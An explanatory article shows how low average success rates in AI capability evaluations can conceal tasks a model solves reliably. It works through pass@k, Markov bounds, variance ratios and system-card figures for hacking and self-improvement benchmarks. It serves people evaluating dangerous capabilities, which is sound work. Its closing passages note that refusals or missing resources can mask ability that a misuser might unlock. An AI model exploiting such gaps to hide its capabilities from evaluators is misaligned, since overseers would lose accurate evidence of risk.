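# Low average success rates that conceal reliably solved tasks in AI capability evaluations

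## Suite averages, per-task success rates and claims of inability

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Evaluators give the model a set of problems, such as hacking challenges or software bugs, check whether it solved each one, and usually publish a single number, the average share of problems solved. Companies and governments use that number, among other things, to decide whether a model is too weak to do serious harm. A low average is often good evidence of weakness, but a model can score close to zero overall while solving one or two of the problems nearly every time.

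A model could have the same 2% average success rate on two sets of 50 hacking challenges for different reasons. On the first set, it has a 2% chance of success at every challenge. On the second, it succeeds every time at one challenge and never at the other 49.

A reader who sees only the 2% will probably picture the even set, where the model occasionally solves any of the challenges. But two sets with the same average can offer very different prospects to someone who wants a particular challenge solved. On the even set, that person should expect to need about 50 attempts for any challenge. On the lopsided set, the model solves one challenge on every attempt and never solves the others. The average is therefore the wrong number to use if the challenge it always solves resembles a real attack.

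### Terms and measures

A *task* is one problem with a pass-or-fail check, and a *suite* is a set of tasks whose results evaluators average. An *attempt* is one independent run of the model on one task, with no memory of earlier runs. The *per-task success probability*, $p_i$, is the chance that a single attempt at task $i$ succeeds, for a fixed model, tools and budget. Giving the model a debugger or twice the time may change $p_i$.

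Evaluators cannot observe $p_i$ directly. They can only measure the *observed success rate*, which is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. After one attempt this is either 0% or 100%, even if the true probability is 40%. A *reliably solved task* is one whose success probability is at least 90%. This cut-off is a convention, and a stricter or looser one would suit other purposes.

The *suite average* is the mean of the per-task success rates. Multiplied by the number of tasks, it gives the *expected solves per pass*, the number of tasks the model solves on average when it tries each one once. Both invented suites come out at 50 × 0.02 = 1. When all tasks count equally, the suite average is the same thing as *pass@1*, the first in a family of measures that allow for repeated attempts:

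$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^{\,k}$$

*Pass@k* is the share of tasks the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. It suits code generation, where a programmer can generate many candidate programs and keep whichever passes the tests. *Pass^k* is the share of tasks the model solves in all $k$ attempts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for simulated customer service, because a booking agent has to get the same request right for every customer who makes it.

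| Measure | Even suite | Lopsided suite |
|---|---|---|
| Per-task success probability | 2% on all 50 tasks | 100% on one task, 0% on 49 |
| Suite average (pass@1) | 2% | 2% |
| Expected solves per pass | 1 | 1 |
| Reliably solved tasks | 0 | 1 |
| Typical observed success rates, 10 attempts per task | 0 of 10 on about 41 tasks, 1 of 10 on about 8, 2 of 10 on about one | 10 of 10 on one task, 0 of 10 on 49 |
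| pass@10 | 18.3% | 2% |
| pass@100 | 86.7% | 2% |
| pass^2 | 0.04% | 2% |
| pass^10 | practically 0% | 2% |

On the even suite, retries raise the chance of solving each task, so pass@k climbs towards 100% as k grows, while pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, falls to 0.04% at k = 2. On the lopsided suite, both measures stay at 2%. The suite average alone is therefore not enough to calculate pass@10. Putting 2% into $1-(1-p)^{10}$ gives 18.3%, which is right for the even suite but about nine times too high for the lopsided one.

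A single pass may not distinguish the even suite from the lopsided one. A model that tries each task once on the even suite has about a 37% chance of solving exactly one of the 50, which is the same result as on the lopsided suite. A second pass nearly settles the question, because the task that succeeded the first time will succeed again with probability 2% on the even suite and with certainty on the lopsided one.

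With real data, the probabilities in the formulas have to give way to counts. Suppose a model makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them succeed. The standard estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k:\; 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k:\; \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over the tasks. The idea is to draw $k$ of the recorded attempts at random and ask how often the draw contains at least one success, or nothing but successes. With 3 successes in 10 attempts there are 45 possible pairs. In 21 of them both attempts failed, so the estimate of pass@2 is 24/45, or 53%. In 3 of them both succeeded, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/45, or 7%. The tempting shortcut of putting the observed 30% into $1-(1-p)^2$ gives 51%, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k.

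### Failed tests as evidence of safety

An *inability claim* is a claim, based on failed tests, that a model cannot do something dangerous. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues wrote in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) that developers largely rely on such arguments, stated or implied, to argue that current systems are safe. Their template, written by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, starts from a feared outcome, such as a technical non-expert using a model to attack critical infrastructure. Evaluators choose suites of hacking challenges that represent the skills involved, set a threshold based on the performance of more skilled human attackers, and test the model. If it scores below the threshold, they infer that it cannot raise the non-expert to that skill level, provided that the tasks are representative and the testing brought out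 the model's full abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) outlines a similar argument, with a list of capability "red lines" and evidence that the system crosses none of them.

AI companies cite poor test results as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In the system card for its GPT-5.6 models (the safety report that accompanies a release), OpenAI placed them below "Critical", its highest risk level, in cybersecurity because they could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies similar reasoning to biology. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 on a test of predicting protein function, against an indicative threshold of 0.60, and OpenAI wrote that low performance on the test "may indicate limited Critical capabilities". These judgements can affect how a company handles a model. When Astra's early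 cybersecurity results were too strong to support a claim of inability, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

Many claims of inability rest on an average, mostly for practical reasons. Comparing a model with a threshold or ranking it against others takes a single number. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most researchers run an agent (a model that acts through tools) exactly once per task and report the fraction solved, in papers, model releases and leaderboards alike. One attempt is too few to give a meaningful success rate for an individual task, but repeated attempts can be expensive. In *ClawBench*, a test of everyday errands on live websites,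 Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) spent an average of $7.51 per task on Claude Sonnet 4.6, or about $1,150 for one pass through their 153 tasks. Ten passes would have cost over $11,000 for that model alone. Even when Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, they kept the average as their main figure for comparing agents.

Both invented suites would have the same score and fall below a threshold of, say, 10%. Goemans and colleagues listed a related weakness of their template, which is that adding up scores within a suite may not represent the full breadth of what a model can do in the real world. In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, urged evaluators to disclose the limits of their results and not to present surface-level scores as complete measures of risk.

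On Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI suite of 22 software-exploitation challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol broke one target, for a score of 4.5%. That score could mean that the model can break that one target reliably, or that it has a 4.5% chance of breaking each of the 22. OpenAI built the suite to learn where systems like its own needed hardening, but the difference matters in practice because all but one of the vulnerabilities were previously unknown software flaws.

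### Variation between attempts, tasks and models

The lopsided suite is an extreme case of variation between tasks, in which one model has very different chances of success on different problems. Two other kinds of variation produce similar-looking numbers and charts, and readers can easily mistake either for evidence about variation between tasks.

Variation between attempts means that the same model gets different results when it repeats the same task. Bjarnason and colleagues measured its effect on averages by running twelve agent set-ups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a suite of 500 real software issues, for 60,000 attempts in all. Each set-up's highest suite average was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points above its lowest. Results varied even for set-ups run at temperature zero, a setting that in theory removes the randomness from a model's choice of words. In one case, two attempts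 at an issue in the web framework Django were identical for their first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). One attempt then searched a single file and produced a broken patch, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task. We can conclude from these two attempts that the task's success probability was neither 0% nor 100%, but we can't conclude anything about how the other 499 tasks differ from it.

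Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a tidy way to keep variation between attempts apart from variation between tasks. Pick a task at random, make one attempt, and record 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The variance of that result splits into two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i(p_i)}_{\text{between tasks}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_i\left[p_i(1-p_i)\right]}_{\text{between attempts}}$$

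In the even suite, all the $p_i$ are equal, so the variance between tasks is zero and the variance between attempts is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. In the lopsided suite, every task either always succeeds or always fails, so the variance between attempts is zero and the variance between tasks is 0.0196. Because the totals are identical, the usual standard error computed from them is 2 percentage points for both averages and can't distinguish the suites. Repeated attempts at the same tasks are needed to see how the total divides.

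Wang wants a trustworthy comparison between models and so treats differences between questions as noise. This makes sense when the questions are a sample from some wider skill. Wang makes an exception for questions that matter in themselves, such as important open problems. Tests for dangerous capabilities belong at least partly in that exception, because a working exploit for one widely used program is dangerous even if the model fails the other 49 tasks in a 50-task suite.

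Variation between models is the kind most likely to mislead, because it is shown as a histogram over tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran eight models once on each of their 153 tasks, for a total of 1,224 runs, and counted how many models passed each task. Sixty-eight tasks (44%) had no passes, one had seven, and none had eight. The mean share of models passing a task was 17.6% and the median was 12.5%, or one model in eight. The histogram is concentrated at its left edge, much as a histogram of one model's success rates would be if that model never solved most of its tasks.

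But the bars show only how many models solved each task, so very different success rates could produce a result of one in eight. Perhaps one model solves the task every time and the other seven never do, or perhaps all eight have a 12.5% chance and one happened to succeed. Even tasks in the large bar at zero may be within the models' reach. If every model had a 20% chance of solving a task, all eight would still fail it about 17% of the time. Some failures also shared a cause outside the models, because several of the sites had anti-bot walls that blocked agents that might otherwise have finished the task.

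The histogram supports Zhang and colleagues' point that a handful of unusually hard tasks does not explain the low scores, but it cannot show whether any one model solves some tasks reliably. GPT-5.4 passed 10 of the 153 tasks, or 6.5%. To find out whether it would pass the same ten again, someone would have to keep the model and its tools fixed, run every task many times, and publish a *per-task breakdown*, which is a table or histogram of the successes and attempts for each task.

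## How much a low average can hide

A model that averages 2% on 50 tasks can have solved at most one of them reliably. The 50 success rates add up to 1, so two of them can't both be 90%. The average doesn't show which tasks the model solved.

The same reasoning works for any suite. With $n$ tasks and an average of $m$, the success rates add up to $nm$. If $K$ of the tasks have a rate of at least $t$, those tasks alone contribute at least $Kt$, and the remaining tasks can't contribute less than zero. So $Kt$ cannot exceed $nm$, which gives an upper bound on $K$:

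$$K \le \frac{nm}{t}$$

This is Markov's inequality. The bound rounds down because $K$ is a whole number. Without further information, it is the tightest bound, because as much of a suite's total as possible could come from tasks with a rate of exactly $t$.

A suite can therefore contain a reliably solved task only if its expected number of solves per pass, $nm$, is at least 0.9. This number depends on the size of the suite as well as the average, so the same average can hide more reliably solved tasks in a larger suite.

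| Tasks in the suite | Expected solves per pass at a 2% average | Most tasks the model can always solve | Most tasks at 90% or above | Lowest average with room for one task at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 4.5% |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.9% |
| 500 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 0.18% |

Setting a safety threshold as a percentage is awkward because the same percentage allows more reliably solved tasks in a larger suite. If a model is considered safe when it scores below 10%, it can reliably solve up to two tasks in a suite of 20 and up to 55 in a suite of 500. Larger suites are still better in most ways, since they cover more skills and give a more precise average.

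### Adding the number of tasks solved

Some reports also give $s$, the number of tasks that the model solved at least once. All the successes then belong to those $s$ tasks, whose rates must average $nm/s$. The best of them can't be below the average of the group, so

$$\text{best observed rate} \ge \frac{nm}{s}$$

If a model averages a 2% success rate on 500 tasks, its per-task success rates add up to 10. If it solved 400 of the tasks at least once, the rate on its best task could be as low as 2.5%. If it solved only 12, the rate on its best task must be at least 83%, which a reader can work out from the average and the number of tasks solved, without per-task results.

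A small extension gives a lower bound on $K$, the number of the $s$ solved tasks with a success rate of $t$ or more. These tasks contribute at most 1 each to the total $nm$, and the others contribute less than $t$ each, so $K$ must be at least $(nm-st)/(1-t)$. With 12 tasks solved and a total of 10, at least eight tasks have a rate of 50% or more. At $t$ = 90% the formula gives a negative number, so a reliably solved task is possible but not guaranteed.

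The lower bound is useful only if the model attempts each task more than once. After one attempt at each task, every solved task has an observed success rate of 100%, so $s$ equals $nm$ and the formula returns 100% regardless of the model's true abilities. $s$ and $m$ must also come from the same attempts, because $s$ tends to grow as lucky successes accumulate.

### Variance as a measure of bimodality

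The bounds limit the extremes. To describe how far the whole suite leans towards all-or-nothing results, we can use the variance of the per-task rates:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-m)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i^2 - m^2$$

A rate between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square. The mean of the squares is therefore at most $m$, and the variance is at most $m - m^2$, or $m(1-m)$. It reaches this ceiling only when every rate is exactly 0 or 1. Dividing the variance by its ceiling gives a measure of bimodality,

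$$\rho = \frac{v}{m(1-m)}$$

which is 0 when all tasks are equally hard, as on the even suite, and 1 when the model either always or never solves each task, as on the lopsided one.

The ratio $\rho$ also affects how likely a model is to repeat a success. If a model has solved a task picked at random, its chance of solving the same task again is $m + \rho(1-m)$. This chance rises with $\rho$, reaching 100% when $\rho$ is 1. When $\rho$ is 0, it equals the average, $m$, so the first success doesn't make a second more likely.

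Terminal-Bench, a suite of command-line tasks, has per-task results for GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex tool, with five attempts at each task. Of the first 20 tasks in alphabetical order, the model solved 16 on every attempt, two on none, one on three attempts and one on a single attempt. The average success rate is 84%. The variance across tasks is 0.114 and the maximum possible at that average is 0.134, so the ratio is 0.85.

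*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proposes publishing essentially the same ratio beside every accuracy figure. The ratio comes from psychometrics, where it is called the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) and measures how well repeated tests of one person agree. The paper classes values of 0.75 or more as good and values below 0.5 as poor, since a high ICC means that an agent behaves consistently. A good ICC is less reassuring for a claim of inability, because a model that solves only a few tasks, but solves them nearly every time, has both a low average and a high ICC.

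Knowing the variance of the success rates, as well as their average, can lower the upper bound on the number of reliably solved tasks. In one of their experiments, GPT-4o with web search made 64 attempts at each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a test for general AI assistants. The average success rate was 6.6% and the ICC was 0.304. The 26 rates add up to about 1.7 (26 × 0.066), so the average alone would allow one question to have a 90% success rate. But the ICC implies that the squares of the rates add up to only about 0.59, and a single rate of 90% would contribute 0.81, so no question can have had a rate above about 77%. In general, if $n$ tasks have success rates with mean $m$ and variance $v$, at most $n(v+m^2)/t^2$ of them can have a rate of $t$ or above.

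However, a low ratio does not rule out a reliably solved task. If a model always solves one task in a suite of 500 and has a 2% chance of solving each of the others, the ratio is only 0.09. The ratio describes the whole suite, so a single task hardly affects it.

Two beta distributions with the same mean show the effect of the ratio. The beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1, with a density proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. Its mean is $a/(a+b)$ and its ratio $\rho$ is $1/(a+b+1)$. The probabilities cluster around the mean when $a$ and $b$ are large, and near 0 and 1 when both are below 1. Beta(2, 98) and Beta(0.002, 0.098) both have a mean of 2%.

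| | Beta(2, 98) | Beta(0.002, 0.098) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success probability | 2% | 2% |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 percentage points | 13.3 percentage points |
| Ratio $\rho$ | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Share of tasks below 10% | 99.96% | 97.6% |
| Share between 10% and 90% | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| Share above 90% | about $9 \times 10^{-97}$ | 1.6% |
| Expected number above 90% in a suite of 500 | practically 0 | 8 |

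If the average success rate is 2%, at most 2.2% of tasks can have success rates of 90% or above. A Beta(0.002, 0.098) distribution of success rates comes fairly close to that limit, and 50 tasks drawn from it have a 56% chance of including at least one above 90%. With Beta(2, 98), which also averages 2%, that chance is practically zero.

### Inferring the spread from summary figures

Few readers get the per-task rates needed to calculate a variance, but other summary figures often contain the same information. The simplest is pass^2, which is the mean of the squared probabilities, so subtracting $m^2$ from it gives the variance directly. The gap between pass@1 and pass@2 is just as good:

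$$v = \text{pass\textasciicircum}2 - m^2 \qquad\qquad v = m(1-m) - (\text{pass@}2 - \text{pass@}1)$$

For a given average, the smaller the gap, the closer the suite is to all-or-nothing.

Evaluators more often publish pass@k for a larger k. This figure would equal the average, $m$, if the model always solved some tasks and never solved the rest, and $1-(1-m)^k$ if all the tasks were equally hard. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes results from the UK AI Security Institute (the renamed AI Safety Institute) on expert-level hacking tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% on pass@1 and 71.4% on pass@5, which is 42% of the way from the all-or-nothing value of 52.4% to the equal-difficulty value of 97.6%. GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% on pass@1 and 90.5% on pass@5, which is 72% of the way from 66.7% to 99.6%. The tasks were less sharply divided into solved and unsolved for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4.

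For large $k$, though, changes in pass@k depend mostly on the tasks a model hardly ever solves, because within the first few dozen attempts it will almost certainly have solved any task with a decent success probability. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) made this precise in *More Bang for the Buck*. If the density of success probabilities near zero behaves like $cp^{\alpha-1}$, the share of tasks still unsolved after $k$ attempts falls in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$, whatever the density looks like elsewhere.

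*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) fits beta distributions to published pass@k curves for several models on coding and mathematics problems. Converted to success probabilities, the fits have a first parameter of about 0.35 and a second between 2 and 20. Such distributions have a peak at zero and a long tail, with no second peak near one. Beta(0.35, 17.15) has this shape and a mean of 2%, and fewer than one task in $10^{18}$ would have a success rate above 90%. So a low average can come from many nearly impossible tasks and a few moderately hard ones, with nothing reliably solved. But a pass@k curve is weak evidence about whether a small second peak exists, because a handful of always-solved tasks raises the whole curve slightly and leaves its shape at larger k unchanged.

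Pass^k has the opposite bias. As k grows, it increasingly counts only the tasks that the model solves nearly every time. According to *GPT 5.4 (xhigh)* (2026), a results page for a set of 151 software tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 55 tasks at least once in three attempts and 35 in all three. The other 20 of those 55 had one or two successes each, so the average success rate across all 151 tasks is between 27.6% and 32.0%. If every task had a 30% chance of being solved on each attempt, we would expect about 99 to be solved at least once and only about four to be solved in all three.

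The third source of information is the standard error, if evaluators computed it across tasks. They do this by dividing the standard deviation of the tasks' observed success rates by the square root of the number of tasks. Anyone who knows the number of tasks can reverse the calculation and recover the variance of those rates. This doesn't work with a standard error that pools all the attempts, because its formula, $\sqrt{m(1-m)/(nr)}$ for $r$ attempts per task, gives the same result for the even and lopsided suites. Mustahsan and colleagues give this pooled formula for confidence intervals, so readers have to check which kind of standard error a report uses.

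The UK institute's margins are useful here because they reflect variation across tasks. Its four scores are all multiples of 1/21, and the margins on its pass@5 scores exactly match a 95% interval across 21 tasks. GPT-5.4's pass@1 margin is 19.2 points, and dividing it by 1.96 gives a standard error of 9.8 points. Squaring that and multiplying by 20, one less than the number of tasks, gives a variance of 0.192. The maximum possible variance at that average is 0.249, so the ratio of the two is 0.77. GPT-5.5's margin is 15.9 points and its ratio is 0.59, which puts the two models in the same order as the pass@5 gap does.

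These ratios are slightly too high, because chance makes observed success rates vary even when tasks are equally hard. With $r$ attempts per task, an observed ratio $R$ corresponds to a true ratio of about $(rR-1)/(r-1)$. If the institute made five attempts at each task, as the pass@5 figures suggest, the corrected ratios are 0.71 for GPT-5.4 and 0.49 for GPT-5.5. The true ratio can't be estimated from one attempt per task, because the formula would divide by zero.

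With so few tasks and attempts, the published figures nearly determine the per-task breakdown. On the same assumptions, GPT-5.4 had 55 successes in 105 attempts, spread over 15 tasks, and only two sets of per-task counts fit the published margin. It solved nine tasks in all five attempts in one set and eight in the other. GPT-5.5 solved between eight and ten tasks every time, so it may have been fully reliable on no more tasks than GPT-5.4, even though its average was 14 points higher.

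### Stable averages

Someone who runs a suite three times and gets 2.0%, 2.2% and 2.0% may take the agreement as a sign that the model is uniformly weak. If anything, it suggests the reverse. When a model repeats the same tasks, only those it sometimes solves and sometimes fails can change the total. The variance of the number solved in one pass is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i) = n\,m(1-m)(1-\rho)$$

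so it shrinks as the tasks become more bimodal. On the lopsided suite the total never moves, while on the even suite it has a standard deviation of 0.99. A suite of 500 tasks that followed the two beta distributions would give about 10 solves per pass in both cases, with a standard deviation of 3.1 for Beta(2, 98) and 0.9 for Beta(0.002, 0.098).

We can use this to estimate the ratio in another way when a report gives the standard deviation of the average over repeated passes. Suppose the average over 500 tasks is 30%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point from pass to pass. If the tasks were all equally hard, the standard deviation would be about 2 points. The observed variance is about a quarter of that in the equally hard case, so $\rho$ is about 0.76.

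By contrast, a standard error computed across tasks grows with the variance between tasks. The same bimodal suite can therefore have a wide margin of error even though its average barely changes between passes. The margin accounts for the other tasks evaluators might have chosen, while repeated passes use the same tasks each time.

The usual advice on dividing a fixed number of attempts among tasks makes reliably solved tasks harder to identify. Mustahsan and colleagues showed that evaluators get the most precise average by testing as many tasks as possible with few attempts each. In their example, where the variance between tasks is five times the variance between attempts, 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 attempts each. But at the limit of one attempt per task, evaluators can't distinguish tasks the model solves reliably from tasks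 it happened to solve once.

### Two published suites

OpenAI-Proof Q&A consists of 20 research and engineering problems that each took OpenAI's own teams more than a day to solve. The model gets the code and run records, and has to diagnose each problem and explain its cause. OpenAI used the test as part of its evidence that GPT-5.5 fell short of "High" capability in AI self-improvement, a level it equates with a good mid-career research engineer.

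The highest of the three scores in GPT-5.5's system card was GPT-5.3-Codex's, at 5.8%. If each of the 20 problems had the same number of attempts, that model's success rates on them would add up to 1.16 (20 × 0.058), so it could have solved one problem every time. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on the card, thezvi put GPT-5.5's own score at 1.7%. Its success rates would add up to only 0.34, so it can't have solved any problem more than about a third of the time.

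The scores also suggest that each model attempted each of the 20 problems six times. With one attempt per problem, every score would be a multiple of 5%, but in the system card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI gave 8.33% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 4.16% for GPT-5.4 and 7.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. Allowing for rounding, all five scores are multiples of 1/120, which is consistent with six attempts per problem. If so, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded seven times in 120 attempts and GPT-5.5 succeeded twice. GPT-5.3-Codex might have solved one problem on all six attempts and another once, or seven different problems once each.

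OpenAI has since dropped the test, explaining in the GPT-6 Astra system card that some of the problems turned out not to be solvable under test conditions. This makes the averages harder to interpret but doesn't affect the bounds. If ten of the 20 problems had been impossible, removing them would have doubled GPT-5.3-Codex's average to 11.7% and left its total at about 1.16. OpenAI's self-improvement rating has also changed for newer models. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

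CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multistage cyberattack and recover when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2-Codex solved none of the benchmark's scenarios. For later models, OpenAI published both Irregular's average and the number of scenarios solved at least once, so we can apply both bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were tested on a newer version with ten scenarios instead of 11.

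| Suite and model | Average | Expected solves per pass | Most tasks at 90% or above | Solved at least once | Best task's rate is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A, GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.8% | 1.16 | 1 | not given | – |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A, GPT-5.5 | 1.7% | 0.34 | 0 | not given | – |
| CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.4 | 9% | 0.99 | 1 | 5 of 11 | 20% |
| CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.5 | 26% | 2.86 | 3 | 7 of 11 | 41% |
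| CyScenarioBench (newer), GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2.7 | 3 | 6 of 10 | 45% |
| CyScenarioBench (newer), GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 5.9 | 6 | 9 of 10 | 66% |

GPT-5.4 averaged 9% across the eleven scenarios, but it never solved six of them and solved the other five about 20% of the time on average. GPT-5.5 solved two more scenarios and doubled the average rate on those it could solve to 41%, so more of its improvement came from greater reliability than from new scenarios. For Astra, the extended lower bound shows that it solved at least three scenarios at least half the time.

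The number of scenarios solved also lowers the upper bound on the success rate for the best one. Based on the average alone, GPT-5.4 could have solved one scenario 90% of the time. But it also succeeded at least once on four others, and those successes count toward the same average. A 90% rate on one scenario would fit a rounded average of 9% only if Irregular made at least 30 attempts per scenario. With 30 attempts, GPT-5.4 would have had 27 successes on that scenario and one on each of the other four. With ten attempts per scenario, it would have had ten successes in all, including between two and six on its best scenario. GPT-5.5, also with ten attempts per scenario, would have had 29 successes, with at least five on its best scenario and no more than two scenarios at nine or ten out of ten.

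### When the bounds loosen

The bounds apply only to the attempts that evaluators made. A model with a true success probability of 90% on a task will fail a single attempt one time in ten, so an average of zero from one attempt per task doesn't prove that the model can't solve any of them. If GPT-5.4's 4.16% on OpenAI-Proof Q&A came from six attempts per problem, the model succeeded five times in total and can't have an observed rate above 83% on any problem. But a model with a 90% success probability on one problem has a 47% chance of failing it at least once in six attempts. Estimating true probabilities from observed rates requires confidence limits, which depend on the number of attempts.

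Rounding matters most in large suites. An average published as 2% could be almost 2.5%, so a suite of 500 tasks could include as many as 12 that are always solved, instead of ten. Even an average published as 0% could be almost 0.5%, in which case as many as two of the 500 tasks could always be solved.

Unequal weights can also raise the upper bound. Suppose a suite has 40 tasks in one category and five in each of two others, and evaluators average the three category scores. Each task in the large category then counts for 1/120 of the result, so a score of 2% could include two always-solved tasks there, compared with one if all 50 tasks had equal weight. To be safe, a reader can replace $n$ in the bound with one divided by the smallest weight.

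Unequal numbers of attempts cause a similar problem when evaluators pool all the attempts. Suppose a model fails 49 tasks ten times each and succeeds on both of its two attempts at the fiftieth. The pooled average is 2 in 492, or 0.4%, and the formula would wrongly rule out a success rate above about 20% on any task. Averaging the per-task rates gives 2%, which correctly allows for one task that the model solves every time. The exclusion for GPT-5.5 on OpenAI-Proof Q&A depends on how many attempts each problem received, since two successes could in principle be a perfect record on a problem with only two attempts.

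If tasks give partial credit, with a full solution scoring 1 and a partial one scoring less, the upper bound still holds but is looser, because partial solutions account for some of the total. The lower bound no longer holds, because a model that earns 2% of the marks on every task averages 2% without solving any of them.

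## Why success rates gather near zero and one

The bounds show how many tasks a model could reliably solve given its average success rate, but whether it reliably solves any depends on why it succeeds or fails. Its success probability on a task tends to be near zero or one when the outcome depends mostly on things that stay the same from one attempt to the next, such as the task's difficulty, and in between when it depends more on things that change, such as which file an agent happens to open first.

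### Spread of difficulty

Exam designers often assume that a person's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the person's ability, $\theta$, and the question's difficulty, $d$. This is the starting point of item response theory, and its usual formula is a logistic curve:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - d$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, measured in logits. The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 90% when ability is 2.2 logits higher, and 10% when it is 2.2 logits lower. Beyond those last two points the curve is nearly flat, so if difficulties vary by much more than the 4.4 logits between them, most tasks have a success probability close to zero or one. When difficulties are spread evenly over a wide range, the density of success probabilities is proportional to $1/[p(1-p)]$, which is lowest at 50% and rises towards both ends.

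Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fitted a curve of this kind for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They measured difficulty by the time $t$ that a human expert needs for the task:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

Here $h$ is the model's time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) and $\beta$ is the slope. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average slope of roughly 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

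With that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon has a 90% chance of completing tasks that take a person about five minutes and a 10% chance of completing tasks that take about 13 hours, which is about 160 times as long. METR's suite covered a far wider range, from one second to 16 hours. If task lengths were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, a model with a four-minute horizon, at the midpoint of the scale, would have a more than 90% chance of success on 27% of the tasks and a less than 10% chance on another 27%.

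Many suites have a cluster of typical tasks and fewer extreme ones. Suppose that $\theta - d$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The success probabilities then have what statisticians call a logit-normal distribution. Setting the slope of its density to zero gives $\theta - d = \mu + \sigma^2(2p-1)$, and the distribution has two peaks when this equation has three solutions. That requires

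$$\sigma^2 > 2 \quad\text{and}\quad |\mu| < \sigma^2 r - \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad r=\sqrt{1-\frac{2}{\sigma^2}}$$

If the typical task has a 50% success probability, $\mu$ is zero and only the first condition matters, so the standard deviation must exceed 1.41 logits. At METR's average slope, this is 2.4 doublings of task length, or about a factor of five.

The second condition is much harder to meet when the average is low. With a standard deviation of 3 logits, the peak near one disappears once the average falls below about 7%. A suite with a 2% average needs a standard deviation of about 3.5 logits, or nearly six doublings of task length, to have two peaks. Even then, only about 0.2% of its tasks would have success probabilities above 90%. A smooth spread of difficulty is therefore a poor explanation for one reliably solved task in a small suite with a 2% average. That task is more likely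 to be an outlier.

Task length explains only part of the spread in success rates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solves about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and never solves another third. At the average slope, the curve fitted to success rate against task length gives GPT-5 a 44% to 59% chance on each of those tasks. With those chances and METR's usual six attempts per task, GPT-5 would solve only about 2% of them every time. For a third to be always solved and a third never solved, difficulty would need a standard deviation of around 5 logits among tasks of almost the same length. The fitted curve gives only the average success rate at each length, so a 50% average can conceal a split between solved and unsolved tasks, just as a suite average can.

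In some domains, length barely predicts success. METR found little relationship between the length of a video and a model's chance of answering questions about it. The price of a freelance programming job also did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Such tasks may still vary widely in difficulty, but showing this would require a better measure than length or price. When a suite contains only near-equivalent tasks, such as 50 versions of the same puzzle, their success probabilities will all lie close to the average.

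### Obstacles shared by every attempt

A model can fail a task for reasons that have little to do with how hard the task is. It may lack the password it needs to log in or the tool it needs to disassemble a program. It may refuse the request every time, or the test environment may crash whenever the task starts. Because every attempt meets the same obstacle, the success probability is zero and extra attempts don't help.

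Obstacles like these can hide a lot of ability. Suppose a model could solve every task in a suite 80% of the time, but nine-tenths of the tasks lack a file it needs. Its average would be 8%. Restoring the file would raise the average to 80% without any change to the model. Someone trying to misuse the model might be able to supply whatever was missing.

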